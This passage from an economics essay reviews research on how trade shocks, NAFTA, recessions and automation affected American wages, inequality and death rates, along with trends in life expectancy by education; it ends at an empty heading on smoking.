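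Models that include wages, prices and profits together give smaller national gains. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) estimated a gain of about 0.2 percent for the United States from the China Shock. Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi (2023) also found an average gain, but some groups of workers lost up to five times that amount. Rodríguez-Clare, Mauricio Ulate and Jose Vasquez found that the national gain shrinks by about two-thirds once the model includes unemployment and people giving up work.

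Even a small national gain could have paid for generous compensation. Congress had set up a program for this, Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 1962. Workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports could get retraining and extended income support, and some older workers who took lower-paid jobs could get part of the difference in wages.

Trade Adjustment Assistance paid out very little. In *The China Syndrome*, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut yearly household wage income by about $549 per working-age adult. Total government payments rose by about $58 per resident, and the program supplied about 23 cents of that. Disability benefits, which people generally lose if they return to substantial work, rose by about $8 per resident.

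Trade Adjustment Assistance might have done more if it had been larger. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications went to more and less lenient investigators, and found that those admitted earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let its authorization lapse.

### NAFTA and death rates

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in January 1994 and removed most barriers to trade among the United States, Mexico and Canada over the next 10 to 15 years. Economists expected it to help the American economy slightly, and most later studies estimated a small gain. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) asked whether it also changed how long Americans lived.

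They used an index that other economists had built to measure how vulnerable each of the 722 commuting zones was to Mexican competition:

vulnerability = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the zone's workers in the industry) × (Mexico's export strength in the industry) × (American tariff on the industry's Mexican goods)

Mexico's export strength in an industry is its share of world exports in that industry divided by its share of all world exports, leaving out sales to the United States. The export and tariff figures are from 1990 and the worker shares are from 1980, so NAFTA could not have influenced any of them. If a tenth of a zone's workers made clothing, Mexico was twice as strong in clothing as in the average industry, and the tariff was 20 percent, clothing would add 0.1 × 2 × 0.2, or 0.04, to the zone's score. An industry with no tariff adds nothing, because NAFTA had no tariff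 to remove. Finkelstein and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that one unit is the gap between the most and least vulnerable quarters of zones. The average zone scores 0.35. The Southeast was especially vulnerable.

They compared death rates in more and less vulnerable zones each year from 1986 to 2008, adjusting for age and comparing zones in the same region with similar industries and populations. Death rates moved in parallel before 1994, then steadily diverged as employment in the vulnerable zones fell. From 1994 to 2008, yearly mortality in the most vulnerable quarter of zones was 1.9 percent higher than it would have been if those zones had been only as vulnerable as the lowest quarter. Scaled to the average zone, the estimated increase is 0.68 percent, with a standard error of 0.19 and a plausible range of about 0.3 to 1.05 percent. If the estimate holds for the whole country,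 that is roughly 16,000 extra deaths a year.

Death rates rose for men and women in every age group, but most for men who were 25 to 44 in 1994. Their mortality was 8.9 percent higher in the most vulnerable zones than in the least vulnerable. These men also lost the most jobs. Older people still accounted for about half of the extra deaths, because their death rates are much higher to begin with. Three-quarters of those older people were women, mostly widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that some of them had depended on money from children who lost their jobs. Deaths from most major causes increased, and surveys found more smoking and worse self-reported health in the vulnerable zones.

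Two other studies found similar effects. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *The Silk Road of Ashes*, independently compared areas with high and low exposure to NAFTA and found a 2.1 percent rise in deaths among people aged 25 to 55. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found more suicides and related deaths, especially among white men, in counties more exposed to a separate trade liberalization.

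The size of the NAFTA effect is less certain than its direction. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared counties instead of zones, looked only at the South, or controlled more closely for how much manufacturing a zone had, the 1.9 percent figure dropped to between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. They call the result with the closer manufacturing control "quite similar" to the original, but it would cut the average zone's 0.68 percent to about 0.38 percent. All the estimates are still statistically distinguishable from zero.

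### Setting the deaths against the gains

To compare deaths with economic gains, one has to express both in the same unit. Finkelstein and colleagues used a percentage of lifetime consumption. For the economic side they took an estimate by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro (2015), whose model of world trade implied that NAFTA raised American real wages by 0.11 percent. They then used this formula:

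overall effect ≈ economic gain + change in life expectancy × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption + 1)

The 1 comes from a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. They tried valuing a year of life at two and at five times a person's yearly consumption, or roughly $100,000 and $250,000.

A 45-year-old man in 1993 could expect to live another 30.38 years. Raising death rates by the estimated amount for 15 years cuts this to 30.35, a fall of 0.093 percent, as if 3 percent of such men each lost a year. With the higher value of life, the deaths are equivalent to losing 0.093 × 6, or about 0.56 percent of consumption. Subtracting this from the gain of 0.11 percent leaves a net loss of 0.45 percent. With the lower value, the net loss is 0.17 percent.

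Their averages for the whole population are also losses, but 25-year-old women, whose life expectancy barely changed, come out slightly ahead in the calculation.

The formula is an approximation and seems to overstate the loss. Solving the underlying equation exactly for the 45-year-old man gives a loss of about 0.35 percent with the higher value of life and 0.08 percent with the lower. If the effect on deaths is also only about half as large, as in the more cautious comparisons, the lower value of life gives a result close to zero. The years of life Americans lost because of NAFTA may well have been worth more than the wages they gained, but this depends on the size of the mortality effect and on how much a year of life is worth.

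The calculation also assumes that local results add up to a national one. If NAFTA made the whole country a little richer, it might have improved health a little everywhere, and a comparison between places would miss this. Finkelstein and colleagues checked whether this mattered by assuming that income causes the whole difference in lifespan between rich and poor Americans, which probably overstates the effect of income. The result hardly changed, because the income gain was small.

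Critics have objected that the study's title is too broad for its findings. *NAFTA and Mortality*, a post on a trade law blog, pointed out that the study measures competition from Mexican imports and not the whole agreement, which also increased American exports and lowered prices. The calculation includes the effects on wages and prices, through Caliendo and Parro's figure, but leaves out possible benefits such as more innovation.

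The post's question about Mexico is harder to answer. Caliendo and Parro estimated that Mexico gained 1.31 percent from the tariff cuts, far more than the United States did, but the study doesn't look at deaths there. NAFTA could have been a net loss for Americans and still positive-sum for the three countries together.

The post also suggested studying Canada, whose factories faced Mexican competition too. If Canadian death rates didn't rise, the cause may have been the lack of help for laid-off Americans rather than the imports. One of the study's authors made a similar point to *The New York Times*, citing Denmark's support and retraining for people who lose their jobs.

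A revised version of the study has a more cautious abstract, which leaves out the 0.68 percent figure and the claim that the deaths outweigh the gains. But in a November 2026 talk, *Great Recessions, Killer Trade Deals*, Finkelstein (2026) still argued that counting health effects can turn an economic gain into an overall loss.

### Why recessions lowered death rates

The NAFTA result seemed odd given earlier findings that death rates usually fall in recessions. Finkelstein estimates that the Great Recession of 2007–09 lowered yearly mortality by about 2.3 percent for at least ten years. Three-quarters of the deaths avoided were among elderly people, few of whom had jobs to lose. This suggests that they benefited from side effects of the recession, probably including cleaner air.

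The difference between the two kinds of job loss seems to come from manufacturing. Finkelstein and colleagues compared how several sources of job loss affect deaths when the share of people with jobs falls by one percentage point. Places where the Great Recession destroyed factory jobs had more deaths, while places where it destroyed other jobs had fewer. The researchers used this pattern to predict the effect of each of the other sources from its mix of lost jobs, as shown in the last column.

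| Source of job loss | Share of the loss in manufacturing | Change in deaths per point of employment lost | Change predicted from the Great Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.4% | +1.1% |
| Chinese imports | 91% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% | – |
| Ordinary yearly changes | 33% | −0.35% | −0.3% |

For each percentage point of employment lost, trade raised deaths by about 1.5 percent, while recessions lowered them by about 0.5 percent. The predictions are close to the measured effects, even though NAFTA and the Great Recession were more than a decade apart and had quite different causes.

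It is less clear why losing factory jobs is so much more harmful. *Trading Goods for Lives* (2026), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, gives two possible reasons. Factory workers are disproportionately men of prime working age, who might suffer more from losing any job. Or factory jobs might be unusually good, with higher pay, stronger unions and longer tenure, so laid-off workers lose more.

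The full study found that in the Great Recession, factory job losses raised deaths even when the workers weren't prime-age men, while other job losses lowered deaths even when the workers were. This suggests that the difference comes from the jobs rather than the workers, though it doesn't show which feature of the jobs matters.

Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that the effect of future economic shocks on deaths will probably depend on how heavily they hit manufacturing. AI that automates office work would mostly destroy jobs outside manufacturing, so on the simplest reading it would not raise death rates. But workers who lost office jobs in the Great Recession could often find similar work once the economy recovered. An accountant whose whole occupation disappears may be more like a laid-off machinist, because both lose a well-paid job they held for years and can't replace. The recession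 data provide little evidence about that case, because no recession has permanently eliminated office work on a large scale.

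## Why growth stopped reaching American paychecks evenly

Most American workers never lost a job to imports and could still expect growth to raise their pay. From the late 1940s to the early 1970s it did, as output per hour and the real income of the median family both roughly doubled. Both have kept rising since then, but output per hour has risen much faster.

### How productivity raises pay

A bakery gains by hiring another baker as long as the baker adds more to sales than to costs. Suppose an extra hour of work adds $30 worth of bread, and bakers earn $30 an hour. If a better oven raises the value of that bread to $36, every bakery can make $6 on each extra hour it hires, so bakeries bid for bakers until the wage reaches $36. Barbers gain too, even though they cut hair no faster, because barbershops must pay enough to keep their staff from becoming bakers.

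For this to work, bakeries have to compete for workers. If the town had only one bakery, its owner could keep most of the $6. The oven also has to raise what an additional baker contributes, not just the average output per baker. An oven that loads and empties itself might double the average by letting the owner dismiss half the bakers, but an extra baker would then add almost nothing.

For a whole economy, average pay follows from an accounting identity:

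real pay per hour = output per hour × labor share × (price of what workers make ÷ price of what workers buy)

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, while the rest goes mainly to owners of capital. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but real hourly pay fell by 0.3 percent. Businesses raised their prices by 4.7 percent and hourly pay by only 3.5 percent. Because output per hour also rose, the labor share shrank by about 3 percent of its previous value. One year is weak evidence of a trend, especially a year with an oil price shock, but over decades the labor share also falls if hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and output per hour combined.

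The identity covers average pay, which can keep up with productivity while the typical worker falls behind. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2018) tested whether typical pay still responds to productivity. They found that between 1973 and 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in median pay. This suggests that productivity growth still raises typical pay and that something else has been holding pay down.

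### Britain's fifty-year pause

Pay also lagged behind output in industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) dated this lag to roughly 1790–1840 and named it "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845.

| | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

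Over the whole 120 years, wages rose by about 150 percent and output per worker by about 177 percent, so workers eventually received most of the gain. But someone who started work in 1790 would probably have died before wages began to rise quickly.

Allen's explanation is that the new factories needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, and owners couldn't easily use more workers in place of machines. Profit rates doubled, and owners reinvested much of their profit. Once Britain had enough machines, each extra worker was worth more and wages rose. If Allen is right, the high profits funded the later wage gains, and taxing those profits away might have delayed the gains.

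Other things also kept wages down. Britain was at war with France for most of 1793–1815, its tariffs made bread expensive, and England's population roughly doubled. Parliament also banned unions from 1799 to 1824. Gregory Clark (2005) argued that the pause was smaller, using different price data to find that real wages rose considerably faster. Allen replied that Clark's price index was faulty, and most historians still accept that wages trailed output for decades.

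### The American figures

In *The great divide*, Case and Deaton (2025) report that mean household income was $115,000 in 2023, up 75 percent since 1967 after inflation, while median household income was $80,000, up 40 percent. From 1970 to 2010 the median rose only 16 percent, or less than 0.4 percent a year.

In *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*, Contreras (2026) reported newer Census data showing that median household income rose about 56 percent, from $56,230 in 1967 to $87,460 in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Two more years of growth account for only a small part of the difference from Case and Deaton's 40 percent. The rest probably comes from a change in the price index that the Census Bureau uses.

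Recent income growth has been uneven both over time and between households. Median household income rose 19 percent from 2013 to 2019 but only 2.5 percent from 2019 to 2025, according to *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026). In 2025, income rose 1.7 percent for households near the top and did not change significantly for those near the bottom. The top fifth received 52.4 percent of all household income and the bottom fifth received 3 percent.

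The labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in late 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. Corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of that income. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the recent divergence largely predate the AI boom.

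Part of the fall in labor's share of income may come from how statisticians measure it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work, so it assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the decline to this kind of assumption. Businesses also spend more than they once did on replacing software and computers, and that spending counts toward capital's share even though nobody receives it as income.

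Company profits would reach most people if most people owned many shares, but few do. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) reports in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the bottom half of American households hold less than 3 percent of wealth, the top tenth 59 percent and the top thousandth 15 percent. Earlier editions of the accounts he cites put the top tenth's share at about two-thirds, so 59 percent may be too low. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin (2020) found that top wealth shares had changed little in three decades when they counted future Social Security benefits as wealth. Those benefits matter to retirees, but nobody can sell them, and their value does not rise with company profits.

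Hourly pay can rise even as the labor share falls. If output per hour rises by 20 percent while the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, hourly pay still rises by 10 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced workers' share also raised output. Their model assumes that firms compete. They note that if firms instead used market power to reduce the labor share, wages would fall too.

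### How much the median really rose

The median can look stagnant or healthy depending on whose income economists count and how they adjust for prices. The table shows Case and Deaton's figure and four from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. All five figures use Census income data.

| Median income since 1967 | Period ends | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Households, Case and Deaton | 2023 | 40% |
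| Households, current Census price index | 2024 | 53% |
| Individuals, current Census price index | 2024 | 71% |
| Families, current Census price index | 2024 | 74% |
| Families, consumer spending price index | 2024 | 88% |

Family income has grown more than household income because households include people living alone. Their share rose from about one in six households in 1970 to more than one in four today. A widow who lives alone instead of with her son adds a low-income household without making anyone poorer. But families gained partly because more women took paid jobs, so some of the rise in family income reflects more hours of work rather than better pay.

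Price indexes differ mainly in how they treat substitution. If beef gets expensive and people switch to chicken, an index with a fixed shopping basket overstates how much their cost of living rose. A chained index updates the basket and usually shows less inflation, so past incomes look lower and income growth looks faster.

The choice of index can't explain the gap between the mean and the median, because it changes both by the same proportion. The mean was about 12 percent above the median in 1967 and 45 percent above it in 2024, according to Advisor Perspectives, an investment website that charts Census data. If the median rose by 53 percent, the mean roughly doubled.

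Taxes and benefits make a larger difference. The official median counts cash income before tax and leaves out benefits such as food aid and Medicaid, according to the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*. It also leaves out employers' payments for health insurance. Richard Burkhauser, Jeff Larrimore and Kosali Simon (2012) found that from 1979 to 2007 the median grew by only 3.2 percent when they counted pretax income per tax return, without government benefits. It grew by 36.7 percent when they counted income per household, adjusted for household size, and included taxes, benefits and health insurance.

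The larger figure is closer to what people had to live on, but it counts health insurance at what it costs. If an insurer pays twice as much for the same operation, the patient's measured income rises but the patient is no better off. The true figure is probably between the two, and closer to the larger one.

### The dispute over the top 1 percent

Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1 percent's share of income after taxes and benefits rose from 9 percent in 1960 to 15 percent in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists at the Treasury Department and Congress's tax committee, put it at 8 percent in 1960 and 9 percent in 2019. Both teams start from tax returns and try to distribute all national income, according to a primer on the dispute from Brookings, a Washington research institute.

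Economists disagree about the top 1 percent's share of national income because tax returns record only about 60 percent of that income, and they have to decide how to allocate the rest. The rest includes health insurance, income that pension funds earn, profits that companies keep, and income that people hide from the tax authorities. Suppose national income is 100 dollars, and the top 1 percent receives 12 of the 60 dollars that appear on tax returns. If it also receives a fifth of the other 40 dollars, its share of the total is 20 percent. If it receives a twentieth of them, its share is 14 percent.

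The two teams allocate hidden income very differently. Tax officials audit a random sample of returns, but the audits find only about a third of the income that officials think people hide. Iselin and Reck (2024) say in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”* that Auten and Splinter's results depend on assuming that audits detect hidden income about equally well across taxpayers. If rich people hide income in partnerships and foreign accounts that auditors rarely penetrate, that assumption understates their share. Piketty and his colleagues assume that hidden income is about as concentrated as reported income. Nobody can check either assumption directly.

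Partnerships are a second source of disagreement. Tax rules let partnerships deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, so a growing part of their income goes untaxed. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment on an article of the same title, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) found that Auten and Splinter had assigned this income to sole proprietors, who are much less rich than partners.

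The teams also differ over taxes and government spending. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* notes that most of the upward trend in Auten and Splinter's figures disappears only when they add taxes and benefits. Adding them requires putting a value on Medicaid and deciding who benefits from the army and who will eventually pay for the deficit.

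In their first reply, *Comment on Auten and Splinter* (2023), Piketty, Saez and Zucman argued that observed income has become far more concentrated, so the concentration of total income could have stayed flat only if unobserved income had become much more equal, which they find implausible. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) quotes Splinter's response that other reasonable assumptions change the top income share little. *Measuring Income Inequality*, a review by Conor Clarke and Wojciech Kopczuk, treats several of these assumptions as contestable. The partnership criticism seems right within its scope, but hidden income matters more, and the available data aren't enough to determine who has it.

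Both methods show that inequality before taxes and benefits has risen since 1980, though Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find a smaller rise than others do. Both also show that real incomes have risen for ordinary people as well as for the rich, and that taxes and benefits have offset part of the growing gap. The two teams mainly disagree about whether taxes and benefits have offset nearly all of that growth in the gap.

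Government benefits went more to the poor than to the middle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that between 1979 and 2016, average income after taxes and benefits rose 85 percent for the bottom fifth of households, 47 percent for the middle three-fifths and 226 percent for the top 1 percent. These figures largely leave out hidden income, so they can't settle the dispute over how much top incomes rose, but they suggest why middle earners might feel they missed out on growth.

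### Education and automation

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that new technology steadily raises employers' demand for educated workers, and that pay gaps widen when schools and colleges don't keep up. In their model,

growth of the college pay premium ≈ (growth of demand for graduates − growth of their supply) ÷ elasticity of substitution

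The demand for graduates and the supply of them are both measured relative to workers without degrees. Goldin and Katz put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other, at about 1.6. The supply of graduates grew by nearly 4 percent a year from 1960 to 1980 but by only about 2 percent a year from 1980 to 2005. If demand grew by 3.5 percent a year throughout, then with supply growing at 2 percent, the ratio of graduates' pay to other workers' pay would rise by about 0.9 percent a year. At that rate, the graduate pay premium would rise from 40 percent to 80 percent in 27 years. Case and Deaton report that the actual premium was 40 percent in 1980 and is 80 percent today.

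The model fits the earlier decades better than the later ones. David Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) found that growing pay gaps between education levels account for 75 percent of the rise in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017. The model also can't explain why some graduates, such as fund managers, pulled so far ahead of other graduates.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace. Workers who had mostly done routine jobs in industries that automated quickly, such as car assemblers, saw their pay fall relative to that of workers whose tasks machines couldn't do. They found that this displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in American pay differences since 1980.

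Automation explains a fall in wages that Goldin and Katz's model can't. In their model, technology only makes workers more productive, so it should not lower anyone's real wage. Yet men without high school diplomas earned less after inflation in 2016 than in 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured automation partly by the fall in each industry's labor share, which weaker unions could also cause, but they found similar results using direct measures such as robots and software.

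### Unions, dominant firms and trade

About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) estimated that the decline of unions explains a fifth to a third of the growth in hourly wage inequality between 1973 and 2007. The higher figure, for men, assumes that unions also raise pay at firms without them, because employers copy union pay or fear that their own workers will unionize.

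Congress also let inflation erode the minimum wage, which was worth about twice as much in 1968 as it is today. This widened the gap between low-paid and middle-paid workers, especially among women in the 1980s. Neither the minimum wage nor unions can explain much of the rise in pay at the very top.

Dominant firms are a better candidate for explaining the fall in the labor share. Autor, David Dorn and three other economists (2020) found that the share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. It hardly changed at the typical firm, and fell mainly because customers moved to large, profitable firms that spend little of their revenue on labor. These firms may have won customers by being more efficient or by shutting out rivals, and these two routes would affect pay very differently. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) found that firms' average markup over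 cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, which points to market power. Critics answer that most of the rise disappears if one counts marketing and management as costs.

Trade hurt factory workers badly during the China Shock, but wage inequality had already risen sharply in the 1980s, when the United States imported little from China. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin did find that labor's share of income fell most in industries that faced more import competition, perhaps because firms moved the most labor-intensive work abroad.

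These estimates add up to more than 100 percent because they overlap. When a car plant installs robots, the union loses members, demand for workers without degrees falls and the owners' share of income rises. The same event would be included in each study's estimate. The evidence for automation and education is strongest for pay differences among ordinary workers, while dominant firms matter more for the split between pay and profit.

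### Other countries, same machines

Comparisons with other rich countries can help separate the effects of technology from those of policy, since those countries had the same computers and often more robots. Germany, for example, has more industrial robots per factory worker than the United States. The *World Inequality Report* (2018), which Piketty, Saez and Zucman helped to write, estimates that the top 1 percent received about 10 percent of pretax income in both the United States and western Europe in 1980. By 2016 their share was 20 percent in the United States and 12 percent in western Europe. Auten and Splinter's methods would give a lower American figure, but they might lower the European one too.

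Autor and Kausik found that the labor share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year in the United States between 1954 and 2019, but rose by 0.06 percent a year in eleven other rich countries between 1995 and 2021. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of top incomes, because the periods don't match and Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that the labor share fell in most countries they studied.

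Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin (2022) found that Europe's higher taxes and benefits mostly don't explain why it is less unequal than the United States. Europeans' incomes are already more equal before taxes and benefits, and the United States redistributes a larger share of its national income to low earners than any European country does. This suggests that the important differences are in how countries set pay and educate workers.

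Germany offers a more direct test because its policies changed. From the mid-1990s many German employers stopped following union pay agreements, and wage inequality grew. Christian Dustmann, Johannes Ludsteck and Uta Schönberg (2009) attributed about 28 percent of the widening between low-paid and middle-paid workers to the decline of those agreements. Technology did not change abruptly in Germany at that time, so policy and bargaining clearly matter. But most of the widening had other causes, which is a reason not to attribute all of the rise in American wage inequality to policy either.

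Equality may also have drawbacks. The median household has a higher after-tax income in the United States than in most of Europe, though Americans also work longer hours. Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier suggested in a theoretical paper that large rewards for success encourage Americans to invent things that more equal countries then benefit from. If so, Europe's record would not show that the United States could have grown as fast with less inequality. However, Sweden and Switzerland have much less inequality than the United States and file more international patents per person.

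## Why American life expectancy fell, and what the recovery shows

Economists disagree about American incomes partly because they have to guess at hidden income, choose a price index and put a value on health insurance. Deaths are much easier to count. Case and Deaton (2023), in *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults*, give this as a reason to judge an economy partly by how long people live. Average lifespan also counts everyone equally, while average income gives more weight to the rich. The two averages usually rise together, but American life expectancy fell in the mid-2010s while income per head kept growing.

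### From one year's deaths to a life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth summarizes a single year's death rates. For each age, statisticians divide the number of people who died by the number of people of that age, which gives a death rate, m. They then work out the probability of dying before the next birthday:

probability of dying = m ÷ (1 + m/2)

The m/2 is there because people who die during a year live through half of it on average. Statisticians then apply these probabilities, age by age, to 100,000 imaginary newborns. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), 553 of the newborns die before their first birthday, 84,133 reach 65, and 58,997 reach 80. Together the 100,000 live 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 each.

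One bad year can therefore distort the figure. The 1918 influenza epidemic cut American life expectancy from 50.9 to 39.1 years, but in 1919 it rose to 54.7.

Deaths at young ages affect life expectancy most. At 2024 death rates, a 30-year-old can expect another 50.3 years and an 80-year-old another 9.4, so one fatal overdose at 30 takes away about as many years of life as five deaths at 80.

### The fall and the rebound

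| Year | American life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 77.6 |
| 2014 | 78.9 |
| 2015 | 78.7 |
| 2016 | 78.7 |
| 2017 | 78.6 |
| 2019 | 78.8 |
| 2021 | 76.4 |
| 2024 | 79.0 |

Case and Deaton count three years of decline in American life expectancy after the 2014 peak, though the 2015 and 2016 figures are the same to one decimal place in the latest series. That decline was only 0.3 years. The pandemic then reduced life expectancy by 2.4 years, and most of the rebound since 2021 is due to the end of the pandemic. The 2024 figure is the highest on record, but it is only 0.1 years above the 2014 peak. Life expectancy had risen by 1.3 years in the ten years before 2014.

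Fewer drug deaths also helped. A fall in accidental deaths, which include most overdoses, accounted for 45 percent of the improvements between 2023 and 2024, according to Arias and colleagues, compared with 11 percent for COVID-19 and 9 percent for heart disease. The overdose death rate fell by 26.2 percent, the largest fall ever recorded, according to *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), a release from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Even so, 79,384 people died of overdoses in 2024. Xu, Murphy and colleagues found in *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (2026) that the death rate among people aged 25 to 34 fell by 16 percent. Robert Anderson, a senior CDC statistician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the rise in life expectancy might just mean a return to "some semblance of normal".

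Some groups have not recovered. In 2024 life expectancy was still 0.7 years below its 2019 level for American Indians and Alaska Natives, at 71.1 years, and 0.1 years below for Hispanic Americans, at 81.8. Black Americans were back to their 2019 level of 74.8 but still about 0.3 years below their 2014 level, after adjusting for a change in how the government classifies race.

The age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an aging population, fell again in 2025. Provisional data in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) put it at 689.2 per 100,000 people, the lowest ever recorded and 4.6 percent below 2024. Ahmad and colleagues did not calculate life expectancy for 2025, but Word & Brown's *U.S. Life Expectancy On Track To Reach Record High* (2026) reports that it was probably another record.

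The size of the 2025 improvement is doubtful, because between the two years the Census Bureau changed how it estimates the population. Deaths among people aged 85 and over rose by about 1 percent while their death rate fell by nearly 8 percent. This implies that the age group grew by about 9 percent in a year, which aging alone could hardly produce. The group accounts for about half of the fall in the overall rate. Even if its death rate hadn't changed, the overall rate would have been about 705, still below the 2019 rate of about 715.

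### The divide between graduates and everyone else

Among 23 rich countries, the United States ranked in the middle for life expectancy in 1980 and last by the early 2000s. In 2024, life expectancy averaged 82.7 years in 11 comparable countries, 3.7 years more than in the United States, according to *How Does U.S. Life Expectancy Compare to Other Countries?* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy organization.

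Case and Deaton found that much of this shortfall comes from Americans without a bachelor's degree, who are nearly two-thirds of adults. They used death certificates, most of which have included education since 1992, and calculated life expectancy at age 25, when most people have finished studying. If American graduates had been a separate country, their life expectancy would have ranked just below Japan's. Americans without a degree had a lower life expectancy than the average person in any of the other rich countries. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the foreign figures include people of all education levels.

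The gap in adult life expectancy between Americans with and without a degree was 2.6 years in 1992, 6.3 in 2019 and 8.5 in 2021. From 1992 to 2010 life expectancy rose for both groups, but faster for graduates. Between 2010 and 2019 it kept rising for graduates but fell for everyone else. The pandemic then cut life expectancy by 1.1 years for graduates and 3.3 for other adults. By 2023, the latest year in Case and Deaton's work, graduates had largely recovered, but people without degrees had regained only a little over half of their loss, which implies a gap of between seven and eight years. The fall in overdoses since then has probably narrowed the gap, because most people who die of overdoses have no degree.

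Case and Deaton are best known for their work on what they call deaths of despair, meaning deaths from drug overdoses, alcoholic liver disease and suicide. The table shows the yearly rates of these deaths per 100,000 people aged 25 to 84, adjusted for age.

| Cause of death | Graduates, 1992 | Graduates, 2019 | Others, 1992 | Others, 2019 | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, alcohol and suicide | 26 | 29 | 43 | 95 | 49 |
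| Cancer | 263 | 136 | 297 | 212 | 43 |
| Heart disease and stroke | 331 | 125 | 418 | 247 | 35 |
| Chronic lung disease | 33 | 16 | 50 | 55 | 22 |
| All causes | 845 | 462 | 1,056 | 908 | 234 |

Deaths of despair account for only about a fifth of the growth in the life expectancy gap between graduates and people without degrees. Much of the rest comes from diseases whose death rates fell for both groups, but faster for graduates. Yet if deaths of despair had stayed at their 1992 rates, life expectancy among people without degrees would barely have fallen between 2010 and the pandemic. These deaths lower life expectancy so much because they often happen at young ages. Case and Deaton treat this calculation as an accounting exercise, since someone who avoids an overdose may still die early of something else.

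### Unequal growth as the explanation

American incomes and lifespans rose together for most of the twentieth century. Case and Deaton argue that the two diverged because the gains from growth went mainly to people near the top, who also kept living longer. People without degrees got little of the growth, and the decline of good jobs damaged their marriages and communities. Average income could therefore rise while earlier deaths lowered the average lifespan.

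They also point to differences in policy. European countries built welfare systems that help people who lose jobs to trade or automation, while some American states passed laws on wages, guns, pollution and tobacco that probably hurt working-class people more than others. Johan Mackenbach and colleagues found that less-educated people die younger in every rich country, but that their life expectancy was falling only in the United States.

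The evidence linking incomes to deaths is mostly that the same people did badly on both. In their 2025 lecture, Case and Deaton say the patterns are far from fully understood and decline to endorse any single account of why the gap grew. A degree might improve health through income, habits, status or ease in dealing with doctors.

### Whether the graduates simply changed

The share of adults with a bachelor's degree rose from about one in five in the early 1990s to 37.7 percent in 2022. Some economists, including Caroline Hoxby (2023), have raised the possibility that the healthiest people without degrees may have moved into the graduate group, leaving the less healthy behind.

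Suppose five people will live to 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86, and only the last has a degree. The graduate average is 86 and the average for the others is 76, a gap of 10 years. If the person who will live to 82 also gets a degree, the graduate average falls to 84 and the other average falls to 74. Both averages are two years lower and the gap is still 10 years, although nobody's lifespan has changed.

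This kind of selection can make people without degrees look less healthy, but it should also lower the average for graduates. Instead, graduates' life expectancy rose every year until the pandemic. Case and Deaton also found that the gap grew from one generation to the next even when the share with degrees stayed the same. Selection may still explain part of the stagnation among people without degrees, if a general improvement in health hid its effect on graduates, but it is unlikely to explain most of the growing gap.

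### Smoking and its long delay

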